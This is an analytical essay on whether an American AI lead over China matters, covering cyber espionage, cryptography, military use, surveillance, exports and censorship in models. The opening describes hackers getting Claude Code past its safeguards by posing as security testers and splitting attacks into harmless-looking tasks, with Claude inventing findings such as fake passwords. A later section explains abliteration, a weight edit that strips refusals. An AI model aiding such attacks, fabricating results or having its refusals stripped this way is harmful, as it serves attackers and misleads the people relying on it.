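A Chinese state-sponsored group has already used an American frontier model for hacking, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

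The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried stolen passwords. Once inside, it copied data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

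Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. The group used mostly standard open-source tools, so AI mainly increased the scale of its work.

During the campaign, Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything. The model dated from 2025, and later ones may need less checking. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state but published few technical details that would let outsiders confirm this.

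The campaign is good evidence that AI helps state hackers, but it also suggests that having the best model doesn't by itself give a country an advantage. When an American company sells access to its model, a Chinese agency may be able to use it through false accounts. The United States has exclusive use of a model only while the developer withholds it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or keeps hostile users out.

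### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most recent case of first access is in cryptography, which protects private messages, payments and software updates. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

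On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

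*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces private talks between the government and the AI laboratories back to the summer. VandeHei reports that the laboratories thought they could plausibly crack encryption with enough compute, though they had not done so. The NSA, the American code-breaking agency, got them to pause. Anthropic has held back such work since October and Google since November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The agency is also considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding.

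An agency that could break widely used encryption could read a rival's messages, including old ones it had recorded and stored. This advantage depends on secrecy. Britain read German Enigma messages for most of the Second World War and kept quiet about it until the 1970s. Washington instead went public on 2 December, when the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption standards (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Beijing could learn from the warning that there were weaknesses to look for, but American officials evidently thought that protecting their own networks was worth that risk.

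It is unclear whether the discoveries gave the NSA anything new. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the laboratories' work, but there is no public evidence that it has.

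China might not need to steal it, because two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others with similar models could too. If the first discoveries came in August and a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind, it could make similar discoveries in March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of that year, and many other organisations will take longer. China's shortage of compute could give them more time, if the attacks need as much computing as VandeHei's account suggests.

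### Drones, planning and weapons research

Outside cyber operations, a better model takes much longer to turn into military power. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", giving AI-driven drones as an example. Bauschard objects that a better benchmark score isn't enough to produce drones. A country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, so its factories may matter more here than the gap between the two countries' models.

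Fielding new military systems can be slow even when speed is a programme's whole purpose. In August 2023 the Pentagon set out, through its Replicator programme, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds.

Armies can update the software on their existing drones much faster. Ukraine and Russia often do so within weeks to get around each other's jamming, and both have drones that can pick out and attack targets without a person's explicit permission. Anthropic's claim is reasonable for such upgrades. But the war is also evidence that autonomous weapons need not be decisive, since both sides have them and neither has been able to use them to end it.

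In intelligence and planning, better models can sort through more images and intercepted messages than analysts have time for, and suggest targets sooner. The PLA wants AI for the same purpose. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its system for analyzing drone footage, in April 2017 and first used it in operations that December. Newer models need less task-specific training, which should speed up deployment, but a military still has to connect them to classified networks and learn when to trust them.

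Faster weapons research could eventually matter most. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in models would extend to many military technologies. The cryptography findings make this more believable for work that is mainly mathematical. For physical weapons, testing and manufacturing limit the gain. Suppose design takes 30% of a ten-year programme and AI makes design ten times faster. The programme would then take 7 + 0.3 = 7.3 years, a useful but not revolutionary saving. For a much larger one, AI would have to speed up testing and manufacturing as well.

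Applying the simple subtraction to leads of different lengths gives these windows, in months:

| Capability | Fielding time | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 24-month lead | Basis for the fielding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for software flaws | 1 | 2 | 6 | 23 | Assumption, based on the Mythos tests |
| AI analysis of drone footage | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | Project Maven |
| Thousands of new drones | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Replicator's target, which it missed |
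| New combat aircraft | about 165 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F-35, from contract to first operational squadron |

Anthropic's claim therefore holds for the first row of the table and for software upgrades to existing weapons, but not for most of what an army buys. With a 24-month lead, the most Anthropic hopes for, it would also hold for intelligence analysis. The table's zeros can understate the benefit of a lead where both countries have to field new equipment, because the rival may be just as slow.

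Countermeasures can also end a military advantage early. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the American Excalibur guided shell hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% after six weeks, because Russia had learned to jam it. An AI system that an enemy learned to deceive could lose its value just as quickly.

### Taiwan

The two armed forces are most likely to fight over Taiwan, and neither side can count on AI to decide the result. In 2022 the think tank CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. American forces also usually ran out of their best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Better AI could help those forces choose targets, but it couldn't supply more missiles during the war.

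China could use a lead in hacking to disrupt American ports, fuel supplies and communications while its fleet crossed the Taiwan Strait. The United States could use such a lead to disrupt the invasion's logistics. Either could change the result of a close battle, so the fourth premise is plausible here even for a marginal advantage. But an invasion needs suitable weather and months of preparation that satellites can see. A government would find it hard to time one to fit a six-month advantage whose start it could not predict. The more realistic danger is that China sets up access to American networks long before an invasion.

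A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan before the American advantage became permanent. This is speculation about what Chinese leaders would believe, and their limits on chip imports suggest that they do not yet expect such an advantage. If they changed their minds, fear of a decisive American advantage could cause a war even if that advantage was impossible.

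### Nuclear deterrence

An AI lead could hardly be decisive while the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, an ability called a secure second-strike capability. China has roughly 600 warheads, some on mobile missiles carried by trucks and some on submarines. The United States has a much larger arsenal and 14 ballistic missile submarines, which are very hard to find.

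AI could make nuclear forces easier to destroy by improving the ability to find them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better surveillance were already making these forces more vulnerable. AI could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals to track mobile launchers, or pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green showed in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American forces had considerable success tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, even without modern AI.

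The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every missile launcher. If China had 100 mobile launchers and each had an independent chance p of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them would be p¹⁰⁰. At p = 0.95 that is 0.6%, and at p = 0.99 it is 37%. Even a 90% chance of destroying them all would require a p of about 0.999. An American president would have to trust an untested system to be that reliable, with cities at stake. Missile defences might stop a few surviving missiles, but they would also have to work the first time. China could respond by making the attack harder, either by adding decoys, moving its launchers more often or building more of them.

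The calculation does not hold if the launchers can all fail for the same reason. A flaw in the network that carries launch orders could stop all 100 from firing, so command systems may be a better target for AI than the missiles are. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked or easy to disrupt by hacking. Crews could also have orders to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. The reply is the stronger argument for now, because there is no public demonstration of AI reliably finding modern missile submarines or disabling a nuclear command network, though no government would publish the details that could settle the question.

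The threat is also lopsided, because China's submarines are noisier and its arsenal is smaller. An American lead would endanger China's deterrent sooner than a Chinese lead would endanger America's. China has already built hundreds of new missile silos and is working on the ability to launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. Fear of a disarming strike is a reason for it to rely more on launching early. American progress in tracking Chinese missiles could therefore make an accidental nuclear war more likely years before it made any president confident enough to strike first.

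## AI and authoritarian rule inside China

The fifth premise of the case is that a lead in AI would shape how people are governed, in China and elsewhere, so it could matter even if it never affected a war. There is good evidence that AI helps the CCP keep control inside China, but most of it concerns cameras and face recognition. It is much less clear that the Party's control depends on being ahead of the United States in AI.

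### The enforcer argument

A dictator can't watch, arrest and imprison people alone. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 people. China would need more than 20 million to match that ratio. Enforcers cost money, and some refuse orders. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. That October the authorities in Leipzig had armed forces ready but let about 70,000 people march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

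Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that AI may free dictators from this dependence. Software can already do some of the surveillance, and machines that are built never to refuse an order might one day carry out punishments too. They wouldn't have to replace everyone, because a regime needs only enough people who will obey, and AI could lower that number. After Xu refused, the Party court-martialled him and found other units that obeyed.

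Entrenching a regime means making it less likely to lose power when people are just as unhappy with it. Cutting a regime's chance of falling from 2% to 1% a year raises its chance of lasting 50 years from 36% to 61%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a single country, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. Purchases of surveillance software show only that officials expect it to work. Better evidence would be protests becoming rarer where police had more AI, or police keeping the same control with fewer officers.

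### What *AI-tocracy* found

The best study of this kind is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. It used a database built from news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

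The economists first asked whether unrest leads officials to buy AI. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so they compared each prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time and adjusted for its economy, population and revenue. They also used the weather, which can make it easier or harder to gather but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. In the simpler comparison, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies) raised police purchases of AI in the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations. With the weather method, the increase was 0.35 to 0.38. That estimate varied with the algorithm's random starting point, however, and the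 median over 100 starts was 0.24.

The next question was whether the AI worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police already had more AI. Their main estimate was

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

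where A is the prefecture's stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. At the average stock the effect is 0.92. At two standard deviations above it, the effect is 0.46, or half as much. High-resolution cameras had no such effect on their own, but AI and cameras together had a larger one than AI alone.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run local government. Adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result. But the margin of error is wide enough that a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI could reduce the effect of the weather by anything from almost nothing to about half. The police may also have improved in other ways when they bought AI, for example by recruiting more informants.

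The staffing result is the most relevant to the enforcer argument. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. This is direct evidence that software can replace some of the people who carry out surveillance, although people are still needed to make arrests.

The economists also found that repression helped the AI industry. After a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, and the firms also became more likely to start exporting. The contracts gave them money and access to police data. To test whether any government contract would have helped as much, the economists compared these firms with firms whose first contracts came from other agencies in similar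 places. The police contracts still led to about 10 more products. Adjusting for firm size and contract value cut this to four, which was not clearly different from zero, although adjusting for contract value may remove part of the real effect.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They measured local unrest, which is much less serious than the fall of a regime, and they couldn't tell whether the boom in face recognition drew resources from other kinds of AI. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release. Because identifying faces is a different task from processing and generating text, the study can't show how much today's language models add to the state's control.

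### Xinjiang

The harshest known use of data-driven policing was in Xinjiang, the north-western region home to the Uyghurs. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to flag people for investigation. According to a leaked bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* cites estimates that a campaign begun in 2016 detained up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people.

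The platform produced more suspects, so the state needed more people to question and guard them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016.

The software did replace the officers' judgement. *The party's AI*, a December 2025 study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, but police had orders to follow the platform without question. An officer who might have left a neighbour alone now had an instruction on a screen and a record of whether he had obeyed it. This is a less dramatic but, at present, more realistic version of the enforcer argument, in which the state keeps its enforcers but gives them less room to be lenient.

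### Courts, police and censors

Shanghai's prosecutors work under similar pressure. The city's "206 System", launched in 2019, combines evidence from police, prosecutors and courts and assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Prosecutors tell defendants what it recommends but not how it works. A newer Shanghai system, which has included DeepSeek's model since March 2025, recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so AI can hardly make convictions more certain, but it can reduce the work they require. Anhui province says its system, introduced in April 2025, cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70%.

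Police were already using AI in 2020, when a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's "City Brain", which pools data from across the city, had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to the system in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar steps that year. Ryan and colleagues did not check most such claims in detail, and they warn that officials and suppliers both have reason to exaggerate. They judge that these police systems are still at an early stage of using generative AI.

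The rules for language models are easier to verify because the government publishes them. Under a 2025 national standard, developers are supposed to test each model on questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must decline at least 95% of the forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of the permitted ones. A related set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

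Ryan and colleagues tested several models on 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 protests in Beijing and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Alibaba's Qwen showed the most signs of censorship, often by leaving out what made a picture sensitive. Its answers were more evasive in Chinese than in English. This form of censorship is harder to notice than a blocked website, because a user who gets a bland description of a photograph may not realise that anything is missing.

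AI also does much of the routine work of deleting posts. More than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that companies still need people to catch satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan. The state is paying for models in minority languages because commercial models handle those languages badly. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on controlling the internet that covered the use of AI, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

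### Requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI has found people apparently working for the Chinese state among its users. In February 2025, its *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) described accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool to monitor foreign social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed them to the Chinese authorities. That October, *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported that another user had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records.

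OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool. It had firmer evidence about a later user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company found online activity matching some of the tactics this user had described, aimed at people in China and at dissidents abroad. These cases are good evidence of what some officials and contractors want, but they don't show how common such tools are, because OpenAI sees only users of an American product that China blocks.

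### Whether AI misleads dictators

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may give dictators a false picture of their own country. Officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and a model trained on those figures reproduces the false picture and makes it look more authoritative. Models also create their own errors. If police search one district more than others, they find more crime there, and a model trained on the results will direct them back there. Residents of a democracy can complain about this and sometimes win, but in China the leaders may never hear about the problem.

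The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument, as Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real censorship model from a Chinese company. People on Weibo already censor themselves, so the model had seen few examples of what they might say in a crisis, and training it on more Weibo posts hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. A censor can therefore fill some of the gaps in its training data with free speech from abroad, though people abroad don't talk about quite the same things.

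The rules for developers make this harder, because they require developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or undesirable. Following the rule leaves a model with fewer examples of the language it is supposed to detect. But the rule applies to services offered to the public, so the police could use a model trained without it.

A better reply is that the argument is about knowing what people think, while much repression only requires knowing where they were. Surveillance did not prevent protests against Covid lockdowns in many Chinese cities in late 2022, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. But police still traced protesters who had covered their faces, and warned them at home. People can hide their opinions in a survey more easily than they can hide what they do from cameras and phone records.

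Both sides could be right. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how repression alone can misinform a ruler. In the model, repression reduces the immediate threat but gives the ruler more to fear from losing power, so the ruler promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes worse decisions. If AI makes repression easier, it could keep a regime in power for longer while making its mistakes more dangerous to its neighbours as well as its citizens.

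### Older methods and the American lead

Much of China's system of control is older than today's AI. The Ideas Letter traces it through the street cameras of the 1990s, the internet filters that followed and the division of neighbourhoods into small, monitored blocks. It cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who calls China a "sentinel state" because it tries to stop opposition before it forms. Even the data-driven policing in Xinjiang came years before ChatGPT. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that Chinese officials hoped AI would help them "get a little bit better" at the surveillance they were already doing.

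The Chinese state has long been able to collect far more text than its employees could read, and language models remove that limit. Suppose 1.4 billion people each send 50 short messages a day. At three seconds per message, reading them all would take about seven million full-time censors. If each message is 20 tokens long and a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the model could read them all for about $140,000 a day.

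The same calculation shows that a lead matters little here, because a small, cheap model is enough. The code for the social media tool that OpenAI found mostly referred to a version of Meta's open-weight Llama with only eight billion parameters. Chinese firms held the top four places in a US government test of face recognition accuracy when Beraja and colleagues were writing. A police bureau can easily manage with an older model, so a longer American lead would do very little for people under surveillance in China.

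Access to compute could matter more than which country has the best model. One estimate puts the number of cameras in China's national network at 600 million. Using a general-purpose model to process one frame a minute from each, at 500 tokens a frame and the same price, would cost about $16 billion a year. Specialised face recognition is much cheaper, but it can't describe what people are doing or identify an apparently political gathering. Export controls could therefore delay the most ambitious kind of surveillance.

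Replacing soldiers and police with machines would take far more capable AI than the United States or China has shown. If that becomes possible, a six-month American lead would give people in China six more months in which an officer could still refuse an order. Preserving that possibility permanently would require keeping the technology from Beijing altogether, which is much harder than staying ahead.

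## Whether Chinese leadership in AI would spread authoritarian government

The fifth premise also covers people outside China. Chinese AI could make other countries less free through sales of surveillance systems, models that carry Chinese political restrictions abroad, influence over technical standards and international bodies, and the example of a successful autocracy. Americans who want to stay ahead often cite this danger. Staying ahead would help only where the danger depends on China leading, because a Chinese product that is cheap and good enough can spread even while an American one is better.

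### Who buys surveillance systems from China

The best evidence on sales of surveillance AI comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched company websites and news stories, and had assistants check each deal by hand. They found 1,636 sales between 2008 and 2021, mostly of face recognition. Chinese companies made the most sales, with 250, followed by American companies, with 215.

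The economists then divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a group made up of autocracies and weak democracies. The average country in each group bought:

| Buyers | Deals with China | Deals with the US | Deals with all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

The less democratic governments made nearly three times as many deals with Chinese companies as with American ones, but about two thirds of their deals were with companies from neither country.

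Mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more of everything, so the economists adjusted for each buyer's GDP and distance. As a benchmark, they used other advanced technologies, such as robots, which China sells about equally to mature democracies and to less democratic countries. Relative to that benchmark, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a plausible range of 2 to 42 points. The American figure was close to zero, at −1.5 points. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between the countries is about 24 points, give or take 25. The evidence that China is more likely to sell surveillance AI to less democratic governments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it differs from the United States in this respect.

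The timing of the purchases suggests that autocracies and weak democracies buy Chinese surveillance AI to control unrest, not only for uses such as managing traffic. When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying the technology that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, with no such rise in the years before or after. Mature democracies did not buy more during unrest, and unrest did not increase purchases of American surveillance AI. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, but Chinese construction projects did not.

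### What the purchases do to the buyers

It is harder to show that Chinese surveillance AI makes a country less free. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more of it during unrest also had larger declines in election quality. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the declines may both be parts of a wider crackdown, and do not claim that the technology caused the declines. Buying American systems during unrest was associated with a similar decline, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

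The economists also found that only one of the 21 countries that bought more later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied the effect on buyers more directly and found that Huawei technology led to more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. This supports the common objection that the buyer's government decides how to use a tool. It also supports the reply that a foreign supplier can make repression easier where courts and voters don't restrain the government.

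Uganda shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for surveillance. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officials access the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, using Israeli-made spyware. Huawei denied it. If the report is right, the Ugandan government chose to spy on Wine, Huawei's staff helped it do so, and a company in a democracy made the spyware.

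Companies in democracies sell surveillance technology too. In "smart city" systems, which link cameras and sensors across a city, Germany came second to China, with 124 deals to China's 158. Defenders of American leadership reply that democracies can restrain their companies. Washington put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on a trade blacklist in 2021, and IBM, Microsoft and Google have each restricted some of their sales. But those three were among 23 American companies in the data, and American sales did not favour autocracies even before the three adopted their policies.

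This trade didn't require China to lead in AI as a whole. Chinese companies built their position by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, helped by police contracts that also made them more likely to export. It isn't clear that they won customers through low prices. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, compared with $21.5 million for contracts from elsewhere, but values were available for only about 5% of deals and don't show how much equipment each buyer got. A longer American lead in frontier models would probably not take many of these customers away, since a camera network doesn't need a frontier model.

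### Political restrictions in Chinese models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and early 2025 about 145 topics in Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time (DeepSeek refused about 36%), while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

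DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model.

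CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a similar difference. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that 12% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in Chinese and 5% in English matched misleading CCP talking points. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

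How much censorship people abroad encounter in Chinese models depends heavily on the language they use. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation in Chinese. Someone in Mexico or Egypt who uses a Chinese model in their own language will probably encounter little of this, while a Chinese speaker in Malaysia may encounter a lot. Models also suppress information in ways that are harder to notice than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts, and found that the answers often left out or reworded sensitive material that had appeared in the reasoning.

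Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what the restrictions protect. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request could concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese models refused considerably more often when the request was about China, which general caution would not explain. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. The overall difference between Chinese and American models in how often they refused political requests was less certain, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded two permissive American models.

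These restrictions mostly protect the Chinese government and don't directly help other rulers. A model that won't help organise a petition in Shanghai may well help with one in Atlanta. The most likely effect abroad is that people learn Beijing's version of Chinese history and of Taiwan's status. That is harmful, particularly to Taiwan, but much less so than the spread of authoritarian government. The harm could grow if other governments asked Chinese companies to block their own sensitive subjects, since the companies already know how to do it.

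These models can also spread without China leading. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, attributes their growing use around the world to open weights and low prices, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* judged DeepSeek's models worse than American ones in performance, cost and security, but said they were contributing to a rapid rise in global use of Chinese AI. But if China led, people who wanted the best model would no longer have an uncensored alternative of equal quality.

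### Whether the restrictions survive modification

A company can enforce political restrictions with a filter on its own website or train them into the model. Only the trained-in restrictions carry over when someone downloads the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) gives some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 has restrictions of this kind. It tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to make R1 censor its answers. V3 censored only about 13% of them, which suggests that DeepSeek added much of R1's censorship in later training. Liu and colleagues also found the different treatment of China in open-weight models.

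Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the restrictions. A popular method is "abliteration". Its users record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction r associated with refusing. They then change each matrix W that writes to the model's internal state to

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

where r has length 1 and I is the identity matrix. The edited model can no longer write anything along r, so it largely stops refusing. The edit teaches it no new facts.

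*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested only two small, heavily compressed models and their abliterated copies on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Abliteration ended all of a Qwen model's refusals to discuss 1989. But the edited model still agreed that Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Adding a four-sentence instruction at the start of the conversation raised the edited model's score to at least 0.93 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). A developer who knows about the bias can evidently correct much of it with very little effort, but a user who trusts the label "uncensored" may never try.

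Ko's more surprising result came from an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. When asked in English whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, the model gave "yes" a probability of 3%. The probability was 6% when the question was written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 91% when the same sentence was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China. One likely cause is the text on the web. In 740,000 web documents, passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. But Nvidia also trained the model partly on output from Chinese models, and the test can't separate the two causes.

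American models can evidently pick up Beijing's views even when no Chinese company is involved in selling them. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a public dataset used to train language models. Neither that research nor a second study the magazine covers shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies. Still, an American lead would not by itself keep this material out of the answers people get.

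Distillation may remove more censorship than abliteration does. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The new model said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But earlier work described in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it.

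The training material could explain the disagreement. CTGT was interested in financial reasoning, and a model trained to copy answers about option pricing would be trained on few answers about Xinjiang. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over. The fairest conclusion for now is that skilled developers can remove most of the restrictions if they test for them, but many people who download a free model won't do so.

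### Standards and international bodies

Technical standards can spread a country's technology without anyone mentioning politics. If a standard for face recognition specifies how a system must store and share images, companies whose products already comply have an advantage, and a government that copies the standard into its tender may exclude the others. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing such standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. Influence there depends on sending experts and having products to sell, which a company can do without having the best language model.

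China also wants a say in the rules for AI. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. Premier Li Qiang later proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly". The offer to members included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

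Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. It describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). The Asian signatories included Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia. The conference that hosted the ceremony also produced action plans on AI development and on ethics (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026)).

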